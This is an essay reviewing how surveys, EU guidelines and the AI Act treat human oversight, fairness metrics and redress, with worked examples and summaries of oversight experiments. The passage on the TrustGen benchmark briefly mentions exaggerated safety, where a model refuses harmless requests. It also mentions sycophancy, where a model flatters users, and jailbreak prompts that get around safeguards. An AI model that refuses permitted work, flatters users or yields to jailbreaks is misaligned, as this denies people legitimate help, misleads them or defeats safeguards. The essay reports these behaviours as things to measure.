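This improves on a list of arrangements because an assessor who followed it would have to watch people at work. It also puts the conditions in a useful order, since a supervisor who doesn't understand the system can't do much with an override button. But it gives no way to measure whether a supervisor is "engaged", which is the assessor's most important judgement. For human agency, the paper suggests that a human-centred design process might itself be evidence of some agency, which would let a company pass just by following such a process. The paper acknowledges that the concepts remain unclear, that existing design principles need more concrete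 examples, and that evaluation will stay difficult as a result.

A measure is not hard to imagine, at least for one part of oversight. Suppose a system makes N decisions, of which E are wrong. A supervisor corrects a share c of the wrong decisions and mistakenly overturns a share f of the right ones. The number of wrong decisions that remain is then

E × (1 − c) + (N − E) × f

In a made-up example, a supervisor reviews 10,000 decisions, 200 of them wrong, and corrects 60% of the errors but overturns 1% of the correct decisions. The supervisor fixes 120 errors and introduces 98, so 178 remain, a reduction of only 11%. If the supervisor overturned 1.5% of the correct decisions, 227 errors would remain, more than with no oversight. An organisation could estimate its own rates by planting cases with known answers in the supervisor's queue.

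Like ε, this measure leaves a lot out. It treats every error as equally serious and doesn't account for a person's wish to have a human decide. The more important difference is that ε follows from the algorithm, so a library that provides ε = 1 in one hospital will provide it in another that uses it in the same way. The values of c and f depend on the particular supervisor, screen and workload, and may be worse at the end of a night shift, so a survey could print the formula but not the result. Experiments on how well people perform this task are a research field of their own.

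### Rights and redress

The surveys cover human rights and redress less well than oversight. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) record this problem most candidly in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, which is not a survey of methods. They argue that people trust an AI model to do something in particular, which they call a contract, and that the EU requirements are a good source of contracts. They divide the seven requirements into 25 factors and look for two things for each factor: a standard form of documentation, such as a datasheet that describes a dataset, and a method of explanation or analysis.

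Fifteen of the table's 50 cells contain "N/A". The table lists no methods or documentation for fallback plans, accessibility, or making AI systems identifiable as non-human. For human oversight, it lists no documentation and only one method, explanations in recommender systems (software that suggests films or products). For redress, it lists a fairness checklist but no method.

For fundamental rights, Jacovi and colleagues again list a fairness checklist as the documentation. For methods, they refer the reader to their row on diversity, non-discrimination and fairness, where the main method is to remove bias by manipulating data. This is useful to a developer concerned about discrimination, but it won't help one whose system might discourage people from joining a demonstration.

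Some blanks in the table result from the choice of columns. Explanation methods, for example, are not meant to compensate a rejected applicant. Fallback plans are blank in both columns, but Li and colleagues describe several engineering methods for them, including algorithms that land a drone safely after a failure. An "N/A" in this table means that two familiar kinds of tool do not fit the factor, but other tools may exist.

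To preserve human rights, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues list human-centric approaches, AI for social good and interactive machine learning (in which people correct a model as it learns), which they call "computing paradigms aligned with this requirement". They don't explain how any of these would protect, say, the right to a fair trial. Their chapter on regulation mentions fundamental rights impact assessments, the instrument the guidelines recommend, as something the European Parliament was then considering.

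Liu and colleagues define accountability mainly as a clear distribution of responsibility, and they assign duties to five roles: system designers, decision-makers, deployers, auditors and end users. End users here are the people who operate the system, and they must follow the instructions and report problems. A person refused a loan by a bank's software holds none of these roles. The scheme can establish who was at fault, but it gives the person harmed no way to start that process or seek redress.

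The same chapter usefully compares external and internal audits. External auditors are more independent, but they often can't see the training data and usually arrive after deployment, when the harm may already have happened. Internal auditors can see everything and act earlier, but they share the interests of the company they audit. For tools, however, the chapter refers readers back to the chapters on the other five dimensions. An auditor could use those tools to check a model's bias, privacy or energy use, but not to check whether a complaints office responds to complaints.

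When a requirement has no metric, organisations usually fill in a questionnaire about themselves instead. *Ethical AI Governance* (McCormack and Bendechache, 2024) describes the evaluation of trustworthy AI as "primarily dependent on self-assessment". Self-assessment is a minor problem for privacy, where an outsider can rerun the test, but a serious one for redress, because the organisation answering the questions is the one people are complaining about.

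### Generative models

The 2021 surveys dealt mostly with models that classify things, for example by labelling an applicant as creditworthy or an image as a road sign. Generative models, which produce text and images, might have prompted a new look at the requirements, since people now use them directly and for almost anything. In *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models*, Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025) review laws, policies and company practices, derive guidelines from them, and build a benchmark called TrustGen, which scores the overall trustworthiness of text-to-image, language and vision-language models out of 100.

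TrustGen's tests for language models cover truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, machine ethics and advanced AI risk. The safety tests check for jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and for exaggerated safety, where a model refuses harmless requests. TrustGen generates fresh test cases and varies their wording, because fixed tests go out of date as developers release new models.

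TrustGen's tests have no heading for human oversight, accountability or redress. The nearest is probably sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which is relevant to human agency because a flattered user may make worse decisions. But the test measures the model's behaviour and can't show whether anyone would notice a bad answer. A language model would get the same TrustGen score whether the company using it checked every answer or none. Huang and colleagues warn that a high score doesn't make a model trustworthy in all contexts.

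They discuss human–AI collaboration and generative agents, which carry out tasks through a series of actions, in chapters outside the benchmark. This is understandable for a benchmark of models, but agents are the hardest to supervise. Someone checking an agent may have to review hundreds of steps, some of them impossible to undo, rather than the single answer a chatbot gives.

More specialised surveys have a similar distribution. The journal *ACM Computing Surveys* asked for reviews of at least one dimension of trustworthy AI and accepted 28 of 106 submissions. *Introduction to Special Issue on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (Part II)* (Calegari, Giannotti and colleagues, 2025) presents 14 of them. It lists independent oversight as a dimension, but groups the articles under fairness, robustness and explainability, apart from an opening article on trust between humans and AI in teams.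 That article and one on human-centred robustness have a strong human element, but none of the 14 has the supervision of deployed systems as its main subject. The call was open to any dimension, so the selection depended on what research there was to review and which reviews passed peer review.

### Why oversight gets so little space

Liu and colleagues' explanation is that surveys cover what has been published, and the special issue suggests that authors do write about the subjects with the most results. But the amount of literature found depends on which fields are searched. Kowald and colleagues found 20 publications on oversight by including work on design, education and human-computer interaction. The qualification Liu's team adds, "especially for computational methods", is therefore the important part of its explanation, because little of the material on oversight consisted of algorithms.

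A second explanation is that oversight depends on the deployment, not just the model. The supervisor's correction rate in the example above changes with the workplace, so a survey can't report it the way it reports a privacy guarantee. This explains why surveys omit results better than it explains why they omit methods. Li's team organised its survey around the product life cycle, including deployment and management, and could have described how to plant test cases in a supervisor's queue or decide how many vehicles one operator can watch. Different workplaces can use the same procedures, even though their results will vary.

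Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues say they offer only a glimpse of methods, yet they cover six levels of robustness and the differences between repeatability, replicability and reproducibility. Limited space can explain why everything is brief, but not why one requirement gets almost five times as many words as another.

The researchers' training probably matters too. Most of them are computer scientists, who know more about adversarial attacks than about shift patterns or complaints procedures. Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher at the University of Vienna, co-wrote the survey with Díaz-Rodríguez, and it has a chapter on the philosophy of AI ethics, but this did not make its passage on how to achieve oversight any longer. If practical methods are what's missing, adding a philosopher won't supply them, and a specialist in control rooms or an official who handles appeals might help more.

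Of these explanations, the link between oversight and deployment seems the strongest, because it also helps explain why the computational literature is thin. Researchers can publish a defence against attacks after testing it on a public dataset, but to test a method of oversight they need an organisation that will let them observe its staff at work, including the mistakes they make.

One could reasonably reply to these criticisms that surveys are meant to orient readers, not tell them how to build systems. Liu and colleagues write to give newcomers a basic understanding and to help experienced researchers keep up, and Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues call their work a primer, so it would be unfair to fault either for not specifying a bank's appeals process. The reply is weaker for Li and colleagues, who promise practitioners "an operational guidebook" with concrete action items.

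Even an introductory survey should tell readers where to go next. Liu and colleagues name the main privacy attacks, three families of defence, further surveys and working software, which is enough for a newcomer to start work. For oversight, they give only three terms from the guidelines and no further reading beyond the guidelines themselves. A page of references to research on how people supervise automated systems would have been easy to add and more helpful than restating the three terms again.

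## Theoretical arguments about the step from principle to design

The surveys say little about oversight. One possible excuse is that a principle such as respect for human autonomy may not imply any specific system requirements. Several philosophers and lawyers have made similar arguments, and much of what they say is convincing. But their arguments also apply to fairness and privacy, which the surveys cover in detail.

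### The comparison with medicine

*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) compares AI development with medicine, where doctors have long worked with four general principles: respect for autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. The EU group's four principles closely resemble them. Mittelstadt argues that principles work in medicine because of conditions that AI development lacks.

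Doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health and have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. AI companies owe that duty to their shareholders. When a bank buys credit-scoring software, the vendor wants a sale, the bank wants fewer defaults and the applicant wants a loan, so ethical decisions become a contest between interests. Mittelstadt argues that strict regulation keeps hospitals from sacrificing patients to profit, even though they also have budgets to balance.

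Medicine also has a long professional history, and some of its most important rules came out of disasters. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on people, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed abuses in American research, including a study at Tuskegee that left Black men with syphilis untreated. The American Medical Association's first code, from 1847, dealt only with professional conduct, and respect for patients' autonomy came much later. AI developers, by contrast, come from many disciplines and may never learn how their design decisions affected people. Mittelstadt finds their professional associations' codes of ethics short and theoretical.

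The third difference concerns methods, and it bears most directly on the technical surveys. Clinical decisions rarely refer explicitly to principles, because ethics committees, professional boards and hospital policies have already turned them into rules and precedents. Mittelstadt writes that AI developers have to turn principles into mid-level norms, and then turn those norms into low-level requirements. Each step requires a new ethical decision that takes account of the technology, its use and local customs. Each decision needs its own justification, so agreement on a principle does not extend to the requirements derived from it.

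A principle can be compatible with several requirements and designs without entailing any of them. Suppose everyone at a hospital agrees that its triage software should respect human autonomy. Some staff conclude that nurses must be able to override the score, and others that patients must be able to ask for a human assessment. If the hospital chooses the first requirement, it could put an override button on the screen or hide the score until the nurse has recorded her own judgement. Methods such as Value-Sensitive Design, which bring ethical questions and affected people into a project, help a team discuss the options. But Mittelstadt points out that these methods can't build a value into a product, and that it is hard to use them to show how far the finished product reflects that value.

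Finally, doctors are more accountable than programmers. Doctors can lose their licences, and patients can sue them for malpractice, whereas a programmer expelled from a computing association can go on programming. Mittelstadt cites a study that found the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. He also cites a meta-analysis that found codes affected behaviour only where organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture.

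This last point has weakened since 2019, at least in the EU, because the AI Act gives providers of high-risk systems binding duties. Developers still need no licence, though Mittelstadt suggests one for those who build high-risk systems. More importantly, shared aims and accountability mostly affect whether developers will follow a principle. Only the point about methods concerns whether they could know what following it involves, and on this Mittelstadt shows only that AI has no proven methods yet. Medicine is evidence that such methods are possible, given a lot of time and institutions that decide cases.

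### Vague by necessity or by choice

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher and member of the expert group, was harsher in a newspaper article he wrote the week the guidelines appeared. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* reproduces parts of it. Metzinger called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", though also the best in the world on the subject. Mittelstadt thinks that any search for common values among so many interests will end in abstractions, but Metzinger's word "deliberately" implies that the group could have been more precise and chose not to be.

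AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* gives some support for this. Ursula Pachl, who represented consumer organisations in the group, recalled that industry members played down the risks of AI. According to Pachl, the head of Digitaleurope, a lobby association whose members include Google, Apple and Microsoft, made sure that the term "red lines" was removed. The head of Digitaleurope declined to comment. A section on long-term risks, to which Metzinger had contributed, was also removed. Häggström (2019), who worked with Metzinger on text that the group did not use, shares his disappointment in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. None of these witnesses is neutral, since they had all wanted a stricter document.

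Still, a red line is about as close to a specification as an ethics document can get, because it names something nobody may build. The AI Act later set several, including a ban on some forms of social scoring. If legislators could agree on wording, the experts probably could have too. But this supports only part of Metzinger's case, because a list of forbidden systems doesn't help a hospital supervise a permitted one.

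### The choice hidden in "avoid unfair bias"

One can prove that the guidelines leave a choice open about fairness. Suppose a bank's software flags loan applicants as likely to default, and the bank wants to know whether the software treats two groups alike. Four quantities describe how the software performs within each group.

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group that would in fact default.
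- PPV, the positive predictive value or precision, is the share of flagged applicants who would default.
- FNR, the false negative rate or miss rate, is the share of defaulters whom the software fails to flag.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of applicants who would repay but whom the software flags anyway.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, uses an equation that connects them:

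FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate can be derived by counting. In a group of N applicants, the software correctly flags N × p × (1 − FNR) defaulters. For every correct flag, it produces (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by N × (1 − p), the number of applicants who would repay, gives the rate.

Suppose the software has a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 in both groups, but half of group A would default, compared with a fifth of group B.

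| Out of 1,000 applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Would repay | 500 | 800 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The bank can truthfully say that flagged people are equally likely to default in both groups and that the software catches the same share of defaulters in each, even though creditworthy people in group A are four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B.

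The bank could equalise the false positive rates, but doing so has drawbacks. If it cuts group A's rate to 5% and keeps precision at 0.8, the software will miss 80% of that group's defaulters. If it instead raises group B's rate to 20% and keeps the miss rate unchanged, the software will wrongly flag another 120 people, and half of its flags in that group will be mistakes. Cutting group A's rate to 5% without changing the miss rate would mean raising precision there to 94%, which requires a better predictor than the bank has.

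This happened with COMPAS, an American tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova examined the records of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and showed that both claims could be true. The recorded reoffending rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If high-risk ratings were equally reliable and the tool missed the same share of reoffenders in both groups, that difference alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The real gap was wider because the tool also missed a smaller share of black reoffenders.

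*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result that does not depend on the cut-off for "high risk". The first of its three conditions is that scores are calibrated, so that in each group, for example, 30% of the people with a score of 30% turn out to be positive cases (here, defaulters). The second is that positive cases have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that negative cases do as well. All three can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the prediction is perfect.

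The reason takes two lines of algebra. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p. If positive cases average y and negative cases average x, then

p = p × y + (1 − p) × x, and therefore p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y)

If x and y are the same in both groups, p must be the same too, unless x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues show that approximate versions of the conditions conflict in the same way, and that human decision-makers face the same limit. Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend a way of choosing among the conditions.

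A threshold chosen for one deployment may not suit the next. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) gives COMPAS a precision of 47% for violent reoffending in data where 17.3% of defendants reoffend. If the tool distinguished risky from safe defendants equally well in a court where only 2% reoffended, its precision would be 8%, and judges who relied on it would detain 12.5 people for each offence they prevented. The same software would therefore meet a 40% precision requirement in one court but not in the other.

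### Why the law does not choose

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, reviewed European discrimination case law and found no fixed test that a developer could use as a measure of fairness. The EU's Court of Justice asks whether a rule affects, for example, "considerably more women than men". In the few cases with figures, it found apparent discrimination where women made up between 80% and 89% of the people affected. One of the Court's advisers thought 60% would probably be too low. A smaller disparity can be enough if it has lasted for years, and the European Court of Human Rights has also accepted a smaller disparity where the people affected belong to a minority such as the Roma.

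The choice of population varies too. The Court of Justice rejected statistics on part-time workers in Berlin because the disputed rule applied to all of Germany, while a German court accepted Bavarian figures for a rule that covered only Bavarian civil servants. Judges settle the threshold, the groups and the population case by case, but an engineer writing an automatic test would have to fix all three in advance.

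Wachter and colleagues think this flexibility is mostly good, but they propose a standard statistic, conditional demographic disparity. It compares a group's share of the people rejected with its share of the people accepted, among people who are similar in relevant respects. Every company would report this statistic, and a judge would decide what it meant. This division of labour is sensible, and there is no obvious reason to confine it to fairness. For example, a hospital could report how many planted errors its nurses caught, and a regulator could decide whether that was enough.

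*Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) finds that computer scientists and judges often leave their assumptions about fairness unstated. A company that uses a ready-made fairness metric may therefore adopt a moral position without noticing.

### Privacy against fairness

To compute any of these measures, a company has to know who belongs to which group, but European data protection law aims to limit the collection of that kind of information. The guidelines acknowledge that such conflicts will arise. Wachter and colleagues describe two discrimination cases, *Kelly* and *Meister*, in which the Court of Justice held that employers did not have to release other employees' personal data to a claimant. The rulings protected privacy but left the claimants without evidence they needed.

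The coin-flipping method from the hospital survey can reduce the conflict. In a made-up example, a bank has 1,000 rejected and 1,000 accepted applicants, and a minority makes up 30% of the rejected and 20% of the accepted. If each applicant reports their group truthfully on heads and answers at random on tails, the reported shares will be about 40% and 35%. The bank can double this 5-point difference to estimate the true difference of 10 points, without learning for certain which group anyone belongs to.

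Coin-flipping makes the estimate less precise. Chance would typically throw it off by about 4 points, compared with about 2 with truthful answers. The bank would need roughly five times as many applicants to get the same accuracy. A small lender with 200 people in each category would have a typical error of about 10 points, as large as the disparity it was looking for. So the conflict is mild for a large bank and severe for a small one, or for a small minority at any bank.

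The 2024 AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, with safeguards, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This eases the legal problem, but providers still have to decide how much privacy to give up to be more certain about whether their systems discriminate.

### Trustworthiness as acceptable risk

The AI Act could have left fewer of these decisions to companies. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) concluded that the Commission's 2021 proposal equated trustworthiness with acceptable risk. The proposal banned systems with unacceptable risks and required any remaining risks in a high-risk system to be acceptable, a requirement that the final Act kept. "Acceptable" is as open to interpretation as "unfair", and under the proposal the developer would usually judge which risks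 were acceptable. Where an outside body checked the system, the developer could choose that body and would pay its fee.

Laux and colleagues also object to a label that a system earns once, before it goes on sale. In their view, an institution becomes trustworthy through repeated controls, communication and accountability. Metzinger goes further and calls "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense because, he argues, only people can deserve trust. Laux and colleagues also point out that the proposed Act had no defined role for the people a system makes decisions about. The final Act added a right to complain to an authority and, for many high-risk uses, a right to an explanation.

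Their most useful warning is that a company could appoint a human supervisor who has almost no effect on decisions, and the public might trust the system more anyway. In a Japanese experiment they review, more people trusted an AI-assisted nursing care plan when they heard that a human was still involved. The evidence is thin. Of the 541 papers their search found, only nine empirical studies met all their criteria, and none had participants from the EU. If the effect is real, though, companies have a commercial reason to advertise oversight but little commercial reason to measure it.

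Ho and Caals (2024), in *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment of Trust*, are more sympathetic. They see risk categories and the CE mark, which shows that a product conforms to EU rules, as stand-ins for judgements that most people can't make themselves. People already use lifts without being able to judge their safety. But somebody still has to decide what the mark certifies. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) argues that such decisions are not merely technical where human rights are concerned, and that they will not make AI more trustworthy unless the people who make them have public legitimacy. A vendor's compliance department seems unlikely to have that legitimacy.

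### When the system changes

Even a complete specification applies to a particular system, and AI systems change after testing. Under the 2024 text of the Act, a high-risk system that undergoes a "substantial modification" counts as a new system and needs a new assessment. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

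*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a triage system in an emergency department during an outbreak that mainly affects older patients. The provider retrains the model overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints and changes the explanations. The hospital's engineers make further changes. Accuracy stays stable, so the provider insists it is still the same system, while many clinicians think it needs a full reassessment.

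Ferrario argues that a system stays the same only if its function, the list of requirements it must meet to count as trustworthy, and its overall level of trustworthiness all stay the same. By this test, the triage software is a new system unless the provider had planned for the changes and its overall level of trustworthiness was maintained. The test can also compare two systems that exist at the same time, a comparison for which Ferrario finds no criterion in the Act. In his example, the provider has sold the triage software to twelve institutions. If one discovers a fault, an authority must decide whether the other eleven are running the same system and need the same correction.

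The weak part is the overall level, which combines accuracy, safety, fairness and other measures into one indicator, so a gain in accuracy could hide worse treatment of older patients. Ferrario leaves the weights to designers, provided they declare and justify them, so designers still decide how much fairness counts. The test also concerns the system more than the people around it. If a hospital cut its night shift from three nurses to one, the software would be unchanged and the oversight much weaker. The Act would probably treat the cut as a modification only if the provider had made staffing part of the stated conditions of use.

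### Who fills in the open terms

Defenders of the guidelines can reply that the guidelines are general on purpose, because a spam filter and a triage system need different rules. The COMPAS figures support this reply, since any single precision threshold would be wrong for one of the two courts. This justifies leaving out the numbers, but not leaving out a procedure for setting them, including rules on who picks the fairness measure and whom they must consult. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an assessment catalogue, provides part of such a procedure. If a developer leaves a risk in place because reducing it would harm another aim, the assessor must examine and justify that priority, and must not call the system trustworthy if the justification is implausible.

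Open terms are normal in law, and courts have applied phrases like "considerably more" for decades without a formula. But courts can only interpret a term when somebody brings a case, and Wachter and colleagues point out that people may never find out that an algorithm put them at a disadvantage. A job applicant who receives an automatic rejection has no idea how anyone else fared, whereas one who hears a manager make a sexist remark has a reason to call a lawyer. Until a case arrives, the company can use whichever metric makes it look best. Technical standards can define these terms without waiting for a complaint, so they may work better, as long as the people who write them are willing to set thresholds.

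The impossibility results show that someone must choose between measures of fairness, but an engineer can then build a system to meet that choice. If the bank decides that false positive rates must match to within two percentage points and accepts unequal precision, its programmers have a specification. A hospital could likewise require nurses to catch 80% of planted triage errors while overturning no more than 1% of correct scores.

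This is why the theory poorly explains the surveys' gap on oversight. Fairness is a contested concept, its measures have been proven to conflict, and the law sets no threshold for it, yet the surveys still offer engineers plenty of measures. Nobody has proved anything comparable about oversight. The hospital has the more practical difficulty of not knowing whether 80% is reasonable to ask of a nurse.

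## Experiments on human oversight

Researchers have tested how well people catch a machine's mistakes, which gives some idea of what to expect from a nurse. Most of the results are discouraging, though they vary a lot with who does the checking and how the work is organised. In the EU this also matters legally, because Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can oversee high-risk systems effectively.

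### What Article 14 requires

A provider can build oversight measures into a high-risk system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. These measures are meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which includes amendments up to July 2026, lists five things an overseer must be able to do. The law sets no threshold for any of them, so an engineer would have to supply details like those in the right-hand column.

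| The overseer must be able to | An engineer would have to specify |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Which known failures the training covers; the test score that qualifies someone to oversee; how often they check error rates, and what change triggers an alert |
| Stay aware of automation bias | The share of planted errors they must catch; the minimum time per case; whether they record their own judgement before seeing the output |
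| Interpret the output correctly | What the screen shows besides the recommendation, such as confidence or the input data; how often overseers must explain an output correctly when asked |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Who has the authority; whether an override takes more paperwork than an acceptance; the highest tolerable rate of mistaken overrides |
| Intervene in the operation or stop the system | Where the stop control is; how many seconds the system may take to reach a safe state; who takes over the work |

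*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the same list into questions for companies that use language models in hiring, such as how often someone monitors the system, how overseers receive alerts, and whether more than one person checks each case. The questions are sensible, but a company still has to decide which answers are good enough.

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The duty about it is the oddest of the five because the overseer must be able to "remain aware" of the tendency, not necessarily resist it. A provider might satisfy a literal reading by putting a warning on the screen. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of over-reliance, and that the awareness duty will be hard to enforce. But Article 26 also places a duty on deployers, who must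 assign oversight to competent, trained staff with sufficient authority (*Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, 2026).

Article 14's only numerical requirement applies to some systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Police and border authorities can be exempt where the requirement is disproportionate under the law.

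### When an overseer adds errors

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. An overseer checks them all, corrects 60% of the errors and overrides 10% of the correct decisions. She fixes 30 errors and misses 20, but she also makes 95 of the 950 correct decisions wrong. The organisation ends up with 115 wrong decisions, compared with 50 without her.

In terms of the earlier correction rate c and mistaken-override rate f, she reduces the number of errors only when

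50 × c > 950 × f

so f must be less than c/19. At a detection rate of 60%, she can afford to overturn at most 3.2% of the correct decisions. Even an overseer who caught every error could afford only 5.3%. The table shows how many errors remain out of 1,000 decisions.

| Errors caught | 2% of correct decisions overturned | 4% | 6% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54 | 73 | 92 | 130 |
| 60% | 39 | 58 | 77 | 115 |
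| 90% | 24 | 43 | 62 | 100 |
| 100% | 19 | 38 | 57 | 95 |

False alarms matter more than detection here because correct decisions outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1. The same overseer would help with a worse system, reducing 200 wrong decisions to 160. With a system that made only 10 mistakes, she would help only if her false alarm rate were below about 0.6%.

The original overseer is still worth having if a missed error does more than about 3.2 times as much harm as a mistaken override, but someone has to judge the relative harm and defend that judgement. A second reviewer can also help. Suppose a colleague re-examines only the 125 decisions she overrode and judges 80% of them correctly. He would confirm 24 of her 30 good overrides and reject 76 of the 95 bad ones, leaving 45 errors, which is barely better than no oversight. Two people with the same training who look at the same screen may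 also well make the same mistakes.

### Risk scores and biased recommendations

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 554 American crowdworkers to predict whether criminal defendants would be rearrested or miss a court date if released before trial. Each person read 25 profiles from a pool of 500 real defendants and rated the risk from 0% to 100%. A randomly chosen group also saw a risk model's predictions, and everyone earned more for accurate answers.

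With a cut-off of 50%, people working alone had a false positive rate of 17.7%, compared with 14.8% for people who saw the model's score and 10.1% for the model alone. Only 24% of the people who saw the score did better than the model, while 64% did worse. More confident people tended to perform worse, and people's opinions of the model's accuracy had no significant relationship with its actual accuracy on their cases.

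Participants also used the score differently depending on race. When the score was higher than the average estimate made without it, it influenced predictions about 26% more strongly for Black defendants than for white ones. Participants set the risk higher than the model did in 30% of their predictions about Black defendants and 22% of those about white defendants. This seems to be partly because they raised the risk for prior arrests and convictions, which the model had already taken into account and which were more common on average among Black defendants in the data.

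The experiment gave overseers little chance to improve on the model, however, because the profiles contained only the five facts the model used, plus race and gender. Participants therefore had almost no relevant information that the model lacked, whereas a judge can hear that a defendant missed a court date because he was in hospital. But judges also have to weigh more than risk. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, warn that a score could make officials pay more attention to risk at the expense of other values, so better predictions might not lead to better decisions. NeurIPS's *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a summary of a talk on their experiments in pretrial release and lending, describes such an increase in risk aversion.

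The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested professionals instead of crowdworkers. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to pay back, and the professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

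About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third used a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality, and the rest used a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants followed both AIs equally often. Without AI, they favoured women. The fair AI removed this preference, and the generic AI led participants to discriminate against women and Italians.

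Gaudeul and colleagues describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, because participants often ignored the AI. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But even a small influence in the wrong direction produced discrimination, despite the warning. This counts against a duty that requires only awareness. Participants had a reason to follow the generic AI, since it predicted performance better than the fair one and most of them would have earned more by following either AI completely. Real recruiters and lenders have similar incentives.

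### Results across many experiments

Each of these studies covers one task, but *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences in performance as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

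The average combines two opposite effects. Where people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One of the experiments found both patterns with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI's help, which was still below the AI's own accuracy. Similar participants classified bird photographs with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

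This raises a difficulty for Article 14, because organisations often buy an AI system because it outperforms the staff who will oversee it. Designers often use explanations and confidence scores to help people interpret an output, but neither made a significant difference on average. However, the experiments varied greatly, and most measured accuracy or something close to it. A person who slightly lowers average accuracy might still prevent a few serious rights violations, and the pooled figure wouldn't show it.

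The pattern persists with generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 newer papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35), though the second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results. This time, explanations went with larger gains over people alone. Dividing the work, for example by giving the person and the AI different sub-tasks, went with better results on both comparisons. These findings are exploratory, since experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

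### Recognising wrong advice

An AI assistant can improve people's work even if they remain poor at catching its errors. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that the accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with a language model's help. When the model's answer came with a citation that the physicians judged to support it, they adopted correct advice more often (77%, up from 34%) but resisted wrong advice less often (35%, down from 92%). Because the physicians judged the support themselves, the wrong answers with supporting citations may have been the more plausible ones. Even so, a provider that adds citations to help overseers interpret an output can't assume that the overseers will catch more mistakes.

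Explanations have a similar weakness. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not restore their accuracy.

Overseers also need to find the right answer after they spot a wrong one. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people received 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, and the model was wrong on 76 of them. When people could see the model's two candidate answers, they adopted its suggestion 77% of the time if it was right and 61% of the time if it was wrong. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion found the right answer in only 29% of cases. An error-detection rate can therefore overstate how well someone oversees a model, because they may recognize an error without being able to correct it.

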